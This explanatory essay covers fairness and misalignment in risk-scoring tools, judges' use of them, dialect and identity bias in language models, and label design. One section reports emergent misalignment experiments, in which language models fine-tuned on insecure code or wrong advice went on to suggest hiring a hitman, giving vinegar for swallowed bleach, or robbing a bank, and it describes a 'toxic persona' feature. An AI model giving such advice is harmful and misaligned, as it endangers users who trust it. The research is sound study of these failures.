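Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be the best choice, at least in some cases, because even a small difference between them greatly widens the range of possible error rates. Her concern is with what happens to people after the tool flags them. If every flagged defendant receives a longer sentence, then for people who would not have reoffended,

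average extra penalty for group A = (longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (FPR in A − FPR in B)

Consider a court that jails defendants flagged as high risk for 12 months and does not jail the rest. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than White defendants who do not reoffend. If a flag instead led to a place on a treatment course, which is the main use the makers of COMPAS had in mind, the same error rates would give Black defendants more help.

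### A theorem about three kinds of fairness

Chouldechova's identity concerns a tool that sorts people into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within each group;
- the same average score in both groups for people who do not have the outcome;
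- the same average score in both groups for people who do have it.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. In a calibrated group, the average score of all its members equals the base rate, so

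*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

Rearranging gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *y* is 1, which forces *x* to be 0. The score is then always right, and the division is undefined.

The paper also proves that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. These results hold no matter how the scores are produced, so they also apply to a judge's estimates of risk, or to a doctor's estimates for a disease that is more common in one group.

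*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) gives a small example with four models trained on data from the US National Institute of Justice. Among people the models predicted would not reoffend, White people were less likely to reoffend than Black people, which seems unfair to White people. But among people who did not reoffend, the models were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to have predicted this for Black people than for White people.

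Perfect prediction is not a realistic way to resolve the conflict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, in which the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Very few validation studies report calibration. In one well-known experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, but the review suggests that this was probably because participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in experiments without that feedback.

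No score can therefore satisfy all three kinds of fairness, and better training data will not help unless it changes the base rates. It would be odd to call every such score misaligned, because that depends on what the developer and the buyer each wanted before anyone saw the results. If Northpointe set out to make scores equally predictive by race, then COMPAS did roughly what its makers intended, and ProPublica's complaint is about that intention. If Broward County bought it on the understanding that defendants who would not reoffend would be equally likely to be rated high risk whatever their race, COMPAS was misaligned with the county's purpose.

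### When the base rates are themselves distorted

All these results rely on recorded arrests, which are only a proxy for offending. Chouldechova acknowledges this as a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably reoffended without being caught.

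If police catch offenders at different rates in the two groups, a score can be equally predictive of arrests in both groups but not equally predictive of crimes. In the example of groups A and B, suppose the police catch everyone who reoffends in A but only three-quarters of those who reoffend in B, whether or not the tool has flagged them.

| | Group A, by arrests | Group B, by arrests | Group A, by offences | Group B, by offences |
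|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% | 40% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The developer's defence now fails, because a flagged person in group B is more likely to reoffend than a flagged person in group A. The gap in false positive rates is also wider than it appears in the arrest data. If the police instead miss a quarter of the offenders in A and none in B, the gap shrinks from 23 to 13 percentage points. Arrest rates vary by place and by type of crime, so we can't safely assume which group's offenders the police miss more often.

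The theorem also holds for actual offending, so distorted data do not refute it, but they leave nobody sure how severe the conflict is. If both groups offended at the same rate, one of the two exceptions would apply, and a score could meet all three conditions for offences while failing them for arrests. The exception does not guarantee a useful score, however, because a score that gives everybody the average risk would qualify and would not help in deciding whom to release.

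The same uncertainty affects claims that equalising error rates means releasing more people who will commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that researchers usually count these crimes by rearrest and so may overstate the increase. Suppose that police again catch three-quarters of the offenders in group B and all of those in A. A borderline defendant in A has a 45 per cent chance of rearrest, and one in B has a 40 per cent chance. If a court could detain only one of them and relied on these figures, it would detain the defendant from A. But the defendant from B is more likely to reoffend, with a 53 per cent chance against 45 per cent. A fairness rule that led the court to detain the defendant from B instead would therefore make the tool less accurate at predicting arrests but more accurate at predicting crimes.

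The rule would do the opposite if the police were missing offenders in A instead. The defendant from A would then have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, and enforcing fairness would do real harm, more than the arrest data show.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that models such as COMPAS make the racial bias in their data worse, and they use causal methods to separate the bias that comes from the data from the bias that the model adds. But they describe ProPublica's Broward records as COMPAS's training data, when ProPublica compiled them from people COMPAS had already scored. Their comparison can therefore show that a model is more biased than those records, but not how much of COMPAS's bias came from its own training data.

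### Equally accurate models that disagree

A particular tool's gap in error rates can be larger than necessary, even if some gap is unavoidable. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) looked for better versions of RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a rating of low, medium or high risk. Twenty of these facts are fixed, such as age at first crime, and 23 can change, such as education level. Prison staff use the rating in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole.

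RisCanvi predicts whether a released prisoner will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. Using this outcome avoids treating an arrest as proof of guilt, though it still misses unsolved crimes. The outcome is also hard to record, because courts are slow and some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. The researchers worked with specialists in sentencing law to turn the legal rules into a labelling program, and corrected it until its output matched the specialists' labels. They then labelled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data.

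Foreigners had a higher rate of return than Spanish nationals, 42 per cent compared with 37 per cent, so the theorem applies. But the researchers found models that were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups. In these models, progress in rehabilitation also cannot raise a prisoner's score. RisCanvi's designers could therefore correct some of its unfairness without giving up accuracy.

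Their training data have an imbalance like the one in ProPublica's sample. For 2015 to 2018, the team included only people who had returned to prison, because the five-year wait for everyone else would not end until after the test period began. The imbalance probably matters less here than in ProPublica's sample, because the training gave equal weight to errors on people who returned and people who did not, and the test group included everyone released in 2019.

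The search produced many models with similar accuracy, but two equally good models may disagree about the same prisoner. A prisoner's parole could then depend on which model the developer happened to choose. If two models are each wrong about 30 per cent of people, and never about the same people, they disagree about 60 per cent of people. The RisCanvi models disagreed substantially less than the theoretical worst case.

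When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk that any of them assigns. This rule is simple to explain, and nobody would stay in prison because of an arbitrary choice between models. But the system would then rate a prisoner as high risk only when every model does, so it would miss at least as many future offenders as any single model in the set. An outside audit had already found that RisCanvi has a high false negative rate. A prison service that cares most about public safety might prefer the average of the models, and nothing about their accuracy would make that choice wrong.

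### Judges with aims of their own

Even if the designers of a risk score agree on one aim, the judge using it may have another. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies a score that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s to keep many low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies out of jail and prison. Anyone who scored below a cut-off was recommended for an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

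The score did affect sentences. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Since the two groups are otherwise very similar, the recommendation is the likely cause. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the offenders who received one.

The researchers estimated the score's overall effect by comparing people who were eligible for it with people who were not, before and after its introduction. The score did not change how many non-violent offenders went to jail or prison. Judges were more lenient with people who had low scores and harsher with people who had high ones. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges jail the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to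 use the score less over time.

The explanation lies partly in how judges treat young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises a defendant's score. But judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Introducing the score made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who spares a high-scoring 19-year-old incarceration may therefore have understood the risk but given more weight to the defendant's lesser blame.

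Stevenson and Doleac suspect that studies of judges' mistakes, including the New York bail study, count some of this deliberate leniency as bad prediction. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing, which should limit the problem, but judges there may still have been reluctant to jail teenagers. Poor prediction is another possible reason for Virginia's disappointing results. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, although it sorted many defendants correctly by risk. They also considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but found no support for this explanation.

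Racial gaps in sentencing did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges made exceptions more often for White defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores.

A later study of Virginia reached a more favourable conclusion. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes Yi-Jen Ho's research on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Tulane does not name the programme, but it is probably the one that Stevenson and Doleac examined, because the state, the types of offence and the recommendation of alternative punishments all match. Ho found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and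 6 per cent for larceny. He also found that judges denied the recommended alternative to Black offenders more often than to similar White offenders.

These findings fit the earlier study, but Ho's claim that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending does not. He reports that about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with about 26 per cent when the judge chose incarceration instead. But judges probably incarcerated the people who worried them most, so the incarcerated group may have been riskier from the start. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem by comparing people on either side of the cut-off, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

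Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame. A judge may face public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, but can point out that the state's tool had rated the person as low risk.

Evidence from Kentucky supports the idea that judges respond to blame as well as to information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the state's bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Judges already had access to predictions of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation should have made no difference if judges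 cared only about information.

Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 per cent increase in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could already see were low risk. The decision to recommend release for moderate-risk defendants changed what judges did, even though the predictions stayed the same.

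Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their strongest evidence is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment with 1,891 cases, the first such trial in a court. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending were about the same as those of judges who did not see it. On its own, the tool would have produced more false positives than the judges did, because it recommended cash bail too often. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

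The Kentucky results are hard to reconcile with "at most modest" effects, since a recommendation changed a large share of borderline decisions there. The review's conclusion seems safer for reoffending than for judges' behaviour. The review also finds no sign that judges follow these tools blindly, and in all three of the main studies it discusses, judges often overruled the tools.

Whether overruling a tool helps seems to depend on the judge. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. To find out why, the researchers collected extra details from case reports. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address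 in another state, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. Forbidding judges to overrule the tool would prevent helpful overrides as well as harmful ones.

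## Language models trained on general text and asked for medical or legal decisions

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained to continue text from web pages and other writing. Nobody chose a training label for the medical or legal decisions that people now ask chatbots to make. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis or a verdict therefore has no description of what the answer estimates, whereas a judge who overrules a COMPAS score knows that it estimates the risk of rearrest.

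### The next word as a label

In the first stage of training, the label for each stretch of text is simply the next word (strictly, the next word fragment). Training lowers

average loss = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ given w₁) + … + log P(wₙ given all the words before it)]

Here each *w* is a word in the training text and *P* is the probability the model assigned to it. If the text reads "the jury found him guilty", the loss on "guilty" is 0.36 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.7, and 1.61 if it gave 0.2. The model has a lower loss when it matches what people write, including about who tends to be guilty.

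A language model is trained to predict the next word, which is a proxy label for good advice. Obermeyer's team could retrain their model to predict illness instead of cost, but the developer of a language model cannot make the same fix, because a prejudice in general text is spread across a vast number of sentences and is not recorded in a separate column of the data.

Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. This can change what the model says without changing every association it learned from the text. If the people judging never compare how the model treats speakers of different dialects, their judgements won't train it to treat those speakers alike.

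### The same message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for a prejudice of this kind against speakers of African American English. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in that dialect and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race, and the two versions meant the same thing, so any difference had to come from the dialect.

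Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for bias against speakers of African American English. The models linked the dialect to words more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists have recorded in surveys since 1933. They also gave its speakers less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist.

In two mock trials, the only evidence given to the language models was a text by the defendant. When the prompt said that the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7 per cent of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1 per cent. When it said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7 per cent of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent for speakers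 of standard English. The gap in death sentences appeared in every model except T5, and that exception was due to one of T5's smaller versions. The conviction test excluded T5 because its vocabulary lacks the words for the verdicts.

These rates pool the translated tweets with a second set in which the tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning, so the content of some tweets may have affected them. The researchers included the second set because people who speak differently also tend to talk about different things, and they report that the two sets gave consistent results overall. They also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

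A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so the conviction rates themselves mean little. The gap between them is more informative, but it could reflect either the verdicts the model recommends or its predictions of what a court would do. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English. If jurors react the same way, a model that predicts more convictions for such speakers could be accurate, but its output would still be bad advice for a judge who wants to weigh the evidence.

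### What feedback training changed

GPT-3 was trained only on text, while its successor GPT-3.5 was also trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues compared the stereotypes each model expressed when a prompt named African Americans (overt) with those it expressed when a prompt only quoted African American English (covert). The stereotypes were adjectives that volunteers had rated from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

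| Average rating of the strongest stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more favorable, but the covert ones hardly changed. Similarly, larger models processed African American English better and showed less prejudice when a prompt named the group, but they showed more prejudice when it only quoted the dialect.

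The paper's claim that models trained on feedback show stronger covert prejudice is too strong. The small increase from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 could easily be due to chance, and the gap between overt and covert prejudice widened because overt prejudice decreased. The comparison covers only nine prompts and one pair of commercial models, which may differ in more than feedback training. It does support the conclusion that a model can stop producing racist statements about a group while keeping the associations behind them.

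Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice came from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. Developers filter out openly racist pages, but no filter targets covert racism. Their explanation is plausible, though nobody retrained these models on cleaner text to check it. The matched tweets, like DeGrave's edited X-rays, show which cue a finished model uses but not which training examples caused this.

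The dialect is also scarce in training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found it in as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major collections, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. The problem may therefore come from both a lack of text by the group and hostile descriptions of it. The paper also cites evidence that the models which score answers during feedback training often give this dialect lower scores. If so, feedback training could reinforce the problem.

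### Retests on newer models

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the matched-text test on ten models whose internals are public. They rendered 260 sentences in four varieties of English and asked each model to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they calculated

score = log P(adjective given the dialect) − log P(adjective given standard English)

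adjusted for the adjective's length. If a model gives "risky" a probability of 2 per cent after one version and 1 per cent after the other, the score is 0.69.

All ten models linked African American English to more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Pidgin did even worse. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige, did better than American English when the writer was a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became more personal. The models therefore seem to respond to prestige as well as race. The Nigerian results are less certain than the American ones because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them.

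*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a 2026 study, reports a related preference for standard English. All six models in the study favored continuing a text in standard English even when the text so far was in African American English. This preference about language does not necessarily imply a negative view of the speaker.

Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black man, and others were written in African American English without stating the user's identity. Stating the identity made the models refuse more often, while using the dialect reduced refusals almost to zero. Answers to the dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the reference text than answers to standard English prompts, but more negative in tone. A dialect speaker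 may therefore get more help but less protection from offensive content. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves and kept them short, so real users might get different results.

The covert associations therefore persist in newer models than the ones Hofmann and colleagues studied. None of these newer studies repeats the mock trials, so it is unknown whether today's models would still convict one group more often. The leading commercial models are harder to test because companies restrict access to the word probabilities that the method needs, which already forced Hofmann's team to change its method for GPT-4.

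### Patients who differ only in their description

Medical researchers run a similar test by changing who the patient is but not the symptoms. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social descriptions. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that, across more than 1.7 million outputs, all nine models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to the review, LGBTQIA+ patients were recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as other groups. All nine models were also more likely to offer advanced scans to patients with high incomes.

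According to the review, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences in the care the models recommended. A patient's circumstances can sometimes justify different care. For example, a doctor may reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight when the same patient with a home could rest there. But income does not change what a scan would reveal. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied offered Black patients too little extra care, whereas these models sent them to urgent care more often. A hospital cannot assume that extra attention is a benefit, because unnecessary invasive procedures also do harm.

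*New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases that doctors had checked, using the same 32 descriptions and a version without any. GPT-5 varied its decisions with the description as much as the older GPT-4o did, and was worse on several measures. It recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41 to 73 per cent of cases for comparable groups.

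*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, from July 2025, found biases in Chinese models as well. Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women, and Baichuan under-represented ethnic minorities when it wrote practice cases for students. The biases differed between models and between tasks, so a hospital cannot rely on an audit of one model to judge another.

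In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing data and distribution shift in emergency triage better than conventional machine learning did. They also tested for bias across combinations of sex and race, and in their title they describe it as pervasive. General text may teach a model enough medicine to keep working at a different hospital, but it may also teach stereotypes that a model trained only on hospital records would be less likely to learn.

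The effect of a patient's wording is harder to test than the effect of the patient's identity, because a change of tone can also change the medical facts. A patient who writes that the pain began "on Monday, or maybe Sunday" has told the doctor less than one who is certain, so different advice may be right. For this reason, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a triage benchmark, both compare the models' decisions with those of human readers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* contains 800 clinical texts, including versions that swap or remove the patient's gender and versions that make the patient sound unsure or more expressive. *Sense and Sensitivity* uses GPT-4o to make similar changes, but its gender tests exclude cases such as pregnancy and ovarian cancer, where a swap would make no sense.

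Small changes to the facts can mislead a model. When Omar and colleagues inserted one invented medical detail into ordinary cases, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-4o. Adding a single instruction cut GPT-5's rate to about 8 per cent. Omar and colleagues report this improvement only for invented details, and the instruction may not reduce the effect of a patient's identity.

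### Emergent misalignment

All these audits change the input to an already trained model. Researchers have to change the training data to learn how it affects a model, and a series of fine-tuning experiments has done so, with surprising results.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team calls emergent misalignment. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4.1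 was about 50 per cent, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same effect. According to Betley and colleagues, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports for their 2025 preprint, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. In one medical example, the assistant tells a parent to give vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach. Up to 40 per cent of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

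*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to eight fields, including health and law. For each field, the OpenAI team had a model write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the wrong ones did in every field. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about car repairs suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

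### Why the apparent purpose matters

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code or models trained to comply with harmful requests. The team therefore suspects that misalignment depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal, since secretly giving a customer dangerous code looks malicious but supplying an example for a class looks helpful.

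An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model can answer as a careful assistant or a reckless one, and the odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of the careful one. The careful assistant gives wrong medical advice 1 per cent of the time and the reckless one 50 per cent. Each wrong answer in the training data multiplies the odds of the reckless assistant by 50, so after three of them the odds are about 125 to 1 in its favour. Each correct answer roughly halves those odds. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, every four answers multiply the odds by about 6, and the reckless assistant eventually becomes far more likely. If one in 20 is wrong, the correct answers more than cancel its effect. If users had asked for wrong answers, the careful assistant would have supplied them too, so the odds would not change.

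Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When they strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in models that fine-tuning had made misaligned, those answers became rarer. They propose that the model learned many characters from general text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

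This resembles underspecification, because "give bad medical advice" and "be a bad character" fit the fine-tuning data about equally well, and the data cannot be used to tell which one the developer meant. Betley and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it does not fit neatly into narrow definitions of misalignment that focus on wrong goals. Incompetence is an equally poor description, since more capable models are more affected.

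### How close this comes to ordinary dataset bias

These experiments are very strong evidence that data can cause misalignment, because they are far better controlled than any court or hospital study. Wang and colleagues used the same model and the same questions and changed only the answers. In the classroom version of the code experiment, even the answers stayed the same.

However, these data are very different from a typical hospital's. A language model wrote the answers to be wrong, and in the main experiments all of them were. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were incorrect. For code, it appeared once three-quarters were incorrect. With data that people had written, they saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already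 slightly misaligned.

The errors in ordinary medical records also look different. If doctors have long prescribed too little pain relief to one group, their notes still seem well-meaning. Fine-tuning on such notes would probably teach a model to undertreat that group, without making it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as recommending bank robbery. The experiments on apparent purpose support this guess, but nobody has tested it directly.

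The risk is more realistic for a company that fine-tunes a model on cheap, unchecked answers to medical questions. It might test the model only on medical questions and never see its answers on other subjects. The damage is easy to undo, at least in this artificial form. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of an insecure-code model to 0.1 per cent, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Early warning may also be possible, because the toxic persona feature became more active when just 5 per cent of the data were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

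### Invented cases and real ones

A fair objection is that invented cases do not show what happens in clinics or courts. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed their tasks, and Betley and colleagues say their questions may not predict practical harm. Direct evidence from hospitals and courts is still lacking. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* lists hospital pilots as a next step for Omar's team.

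The effects could be smaller in practice, because real case files contain witness statements and laboratory results that may outweigh a defendant's grammar or a line about a patient's income. Judges and doctors can also reject a model's advice, and judges often overrule risk scores. But they do not reliably catch bad advice, as Jabbour's experiment with biased diagnostic models showed. A stereotype in a language model would be harder to spot, because the model can write a fluent justification that never mentions race.

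The effects could also be larger in real files, where dialect appears alongside a person's neighbourhood, job and any criminal record. These details may carry their own associations, and the matched-text design deliberately excludes them.

Observing a model in a clinic would not be enough to show whether it is biased, because real patients differ in more than identity. If the model sends more Black patients to urgent care, they may have been sicker. Invented cases rule this out by changing only the patient's identity. A hospital could combine the two approaches during local validation by rerunning the model on real records with only each patient's stated identity changed. That would show whether the bias persists in full, messy records. Finding out whether it harms patients would take a randomised trial of the kind that van Amsterdam's team recommends.

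## Labels about facts used to judge whether a rule was broken

Some systems judge whether somebody broke a rule. A social media company, for example, might want software that finds posts in breach of its code of conduct. To train it, developers often ask people factual questions, such as whether a post contains obscene language, and have the software apply the rule. Even if people answer carefully, the software may find more violations than the same people would if asked directly whether each post broke the rule.

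### Two questions about one dog

Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and a developer wants software to enforce the ban. The developer can show people a photograph of a dog and ask whether it is large and whether it looks aggressive. Their answers are descriptive labels, which are answers to factual questions about an item. If the developer instead shows people the rule with the photograph and asks whether the dog breaks the rule, their answers are normative labels.

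Descriptive labels are convenient because one set can serve many rules. If the building next door bans only aggressive dogs, the developer changes a line of code and keeps the labels. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* adds that such data are often readily available and appeal to people's idea of objective judgment. To get from facts to a verdict, the developer adds an if-then rule:

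if the dog is large, or badly groomed, or aggressive, then it breaks the code

Using factual labels to judge whether a rule was broken assumes, for example, that people who would call a dog large would also say it breaks a rule against large dogs. The assumption can hold even if people disagree about what "large" means. If 12 in 20 people think a dog is large, then about 12 in 20 should also think it breaks the rule.

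### Four invented codes

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms*. According to Zewe's MIT News article, *Study*, the team came across the problem during a different project, when people gave different answers about the same data depending on the kind of question they were asked. The researchers then wrote four codes. Each code has three features, and an item breaks the code if it has any one of them.

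| Code | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

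For each code, the team collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the descriptive condition, 20 people per item answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the rule, and the researchers applied the if-then rule to their answers. In the normative condition, another 20 people per item read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment.

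The descriptive labels produced more violations under all four codes. Counting gaps in either direction, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. The net excess of violations under descriptive labels was less than 8 points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

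The researchers also tested each item separately. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 per cent for comments to 37.8 per cent for meals, and was 63 per cent among meals where people disagreed about the facts. With only 20 people in each group, an item that divides opinion needs a gap of about seven votes to be significant, so the test probably missed many real differences. It can also flag up to 5 per cent of items by chance, so the 3.5 per cent for comments is not evidence of a difference on any particular comment. The evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000.

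The team chose items that could arguably have at least one forbidden feature. A random sample of dogs or lunches would contain more obvious cases, so the gap would probably be smaller.

### What the labels did to the models

The researchers then trained neural networks on each set of labels and tested them on items held back from training, using the normative labels as the right answers. The networks trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly predicted more violations under every code. Switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding noise to 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or removing 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

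On the forum comments, normative labels improved accuracy more than a larger network did, although developers put a lot of effort into choosing a better network. Replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, while giving the small model normative labels improved it by about 5.5 per cent. This comparison is less secure than those for the photographs, because the results for comments varied a good deal between training runs and the gain was not significant in every test.

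This is a counterfactual test because only the question put to the labellers changed. The comparison with noise describes only the size of the loss. Errors in the descriptive labels are mostly towards finding a violation, so collecting more of these labels would not average the errors out, as it would with random noise.

### Why people found fewer violations

People in the normative condition may have answered differently because they knew the setting. Someone who knows that an outfit is for the office may have a stricter idea of "high skin exposure" than someone who imagines a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which people answered the factual questions after learning the setting, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. Their answers still differed significantly from the normative labels. Knowing the setting made no significant difference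 to the descriptive labels for meals and dogs, but for comments it increased the share of items that differed significantly from the normative condition from about 4 to 10 per cent.

Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did the order of the questions. The wording might have mattered because people often choose differently when the same option sounds like a loss rather than a gain. As for order, an older experiment had found that jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed a small effect.

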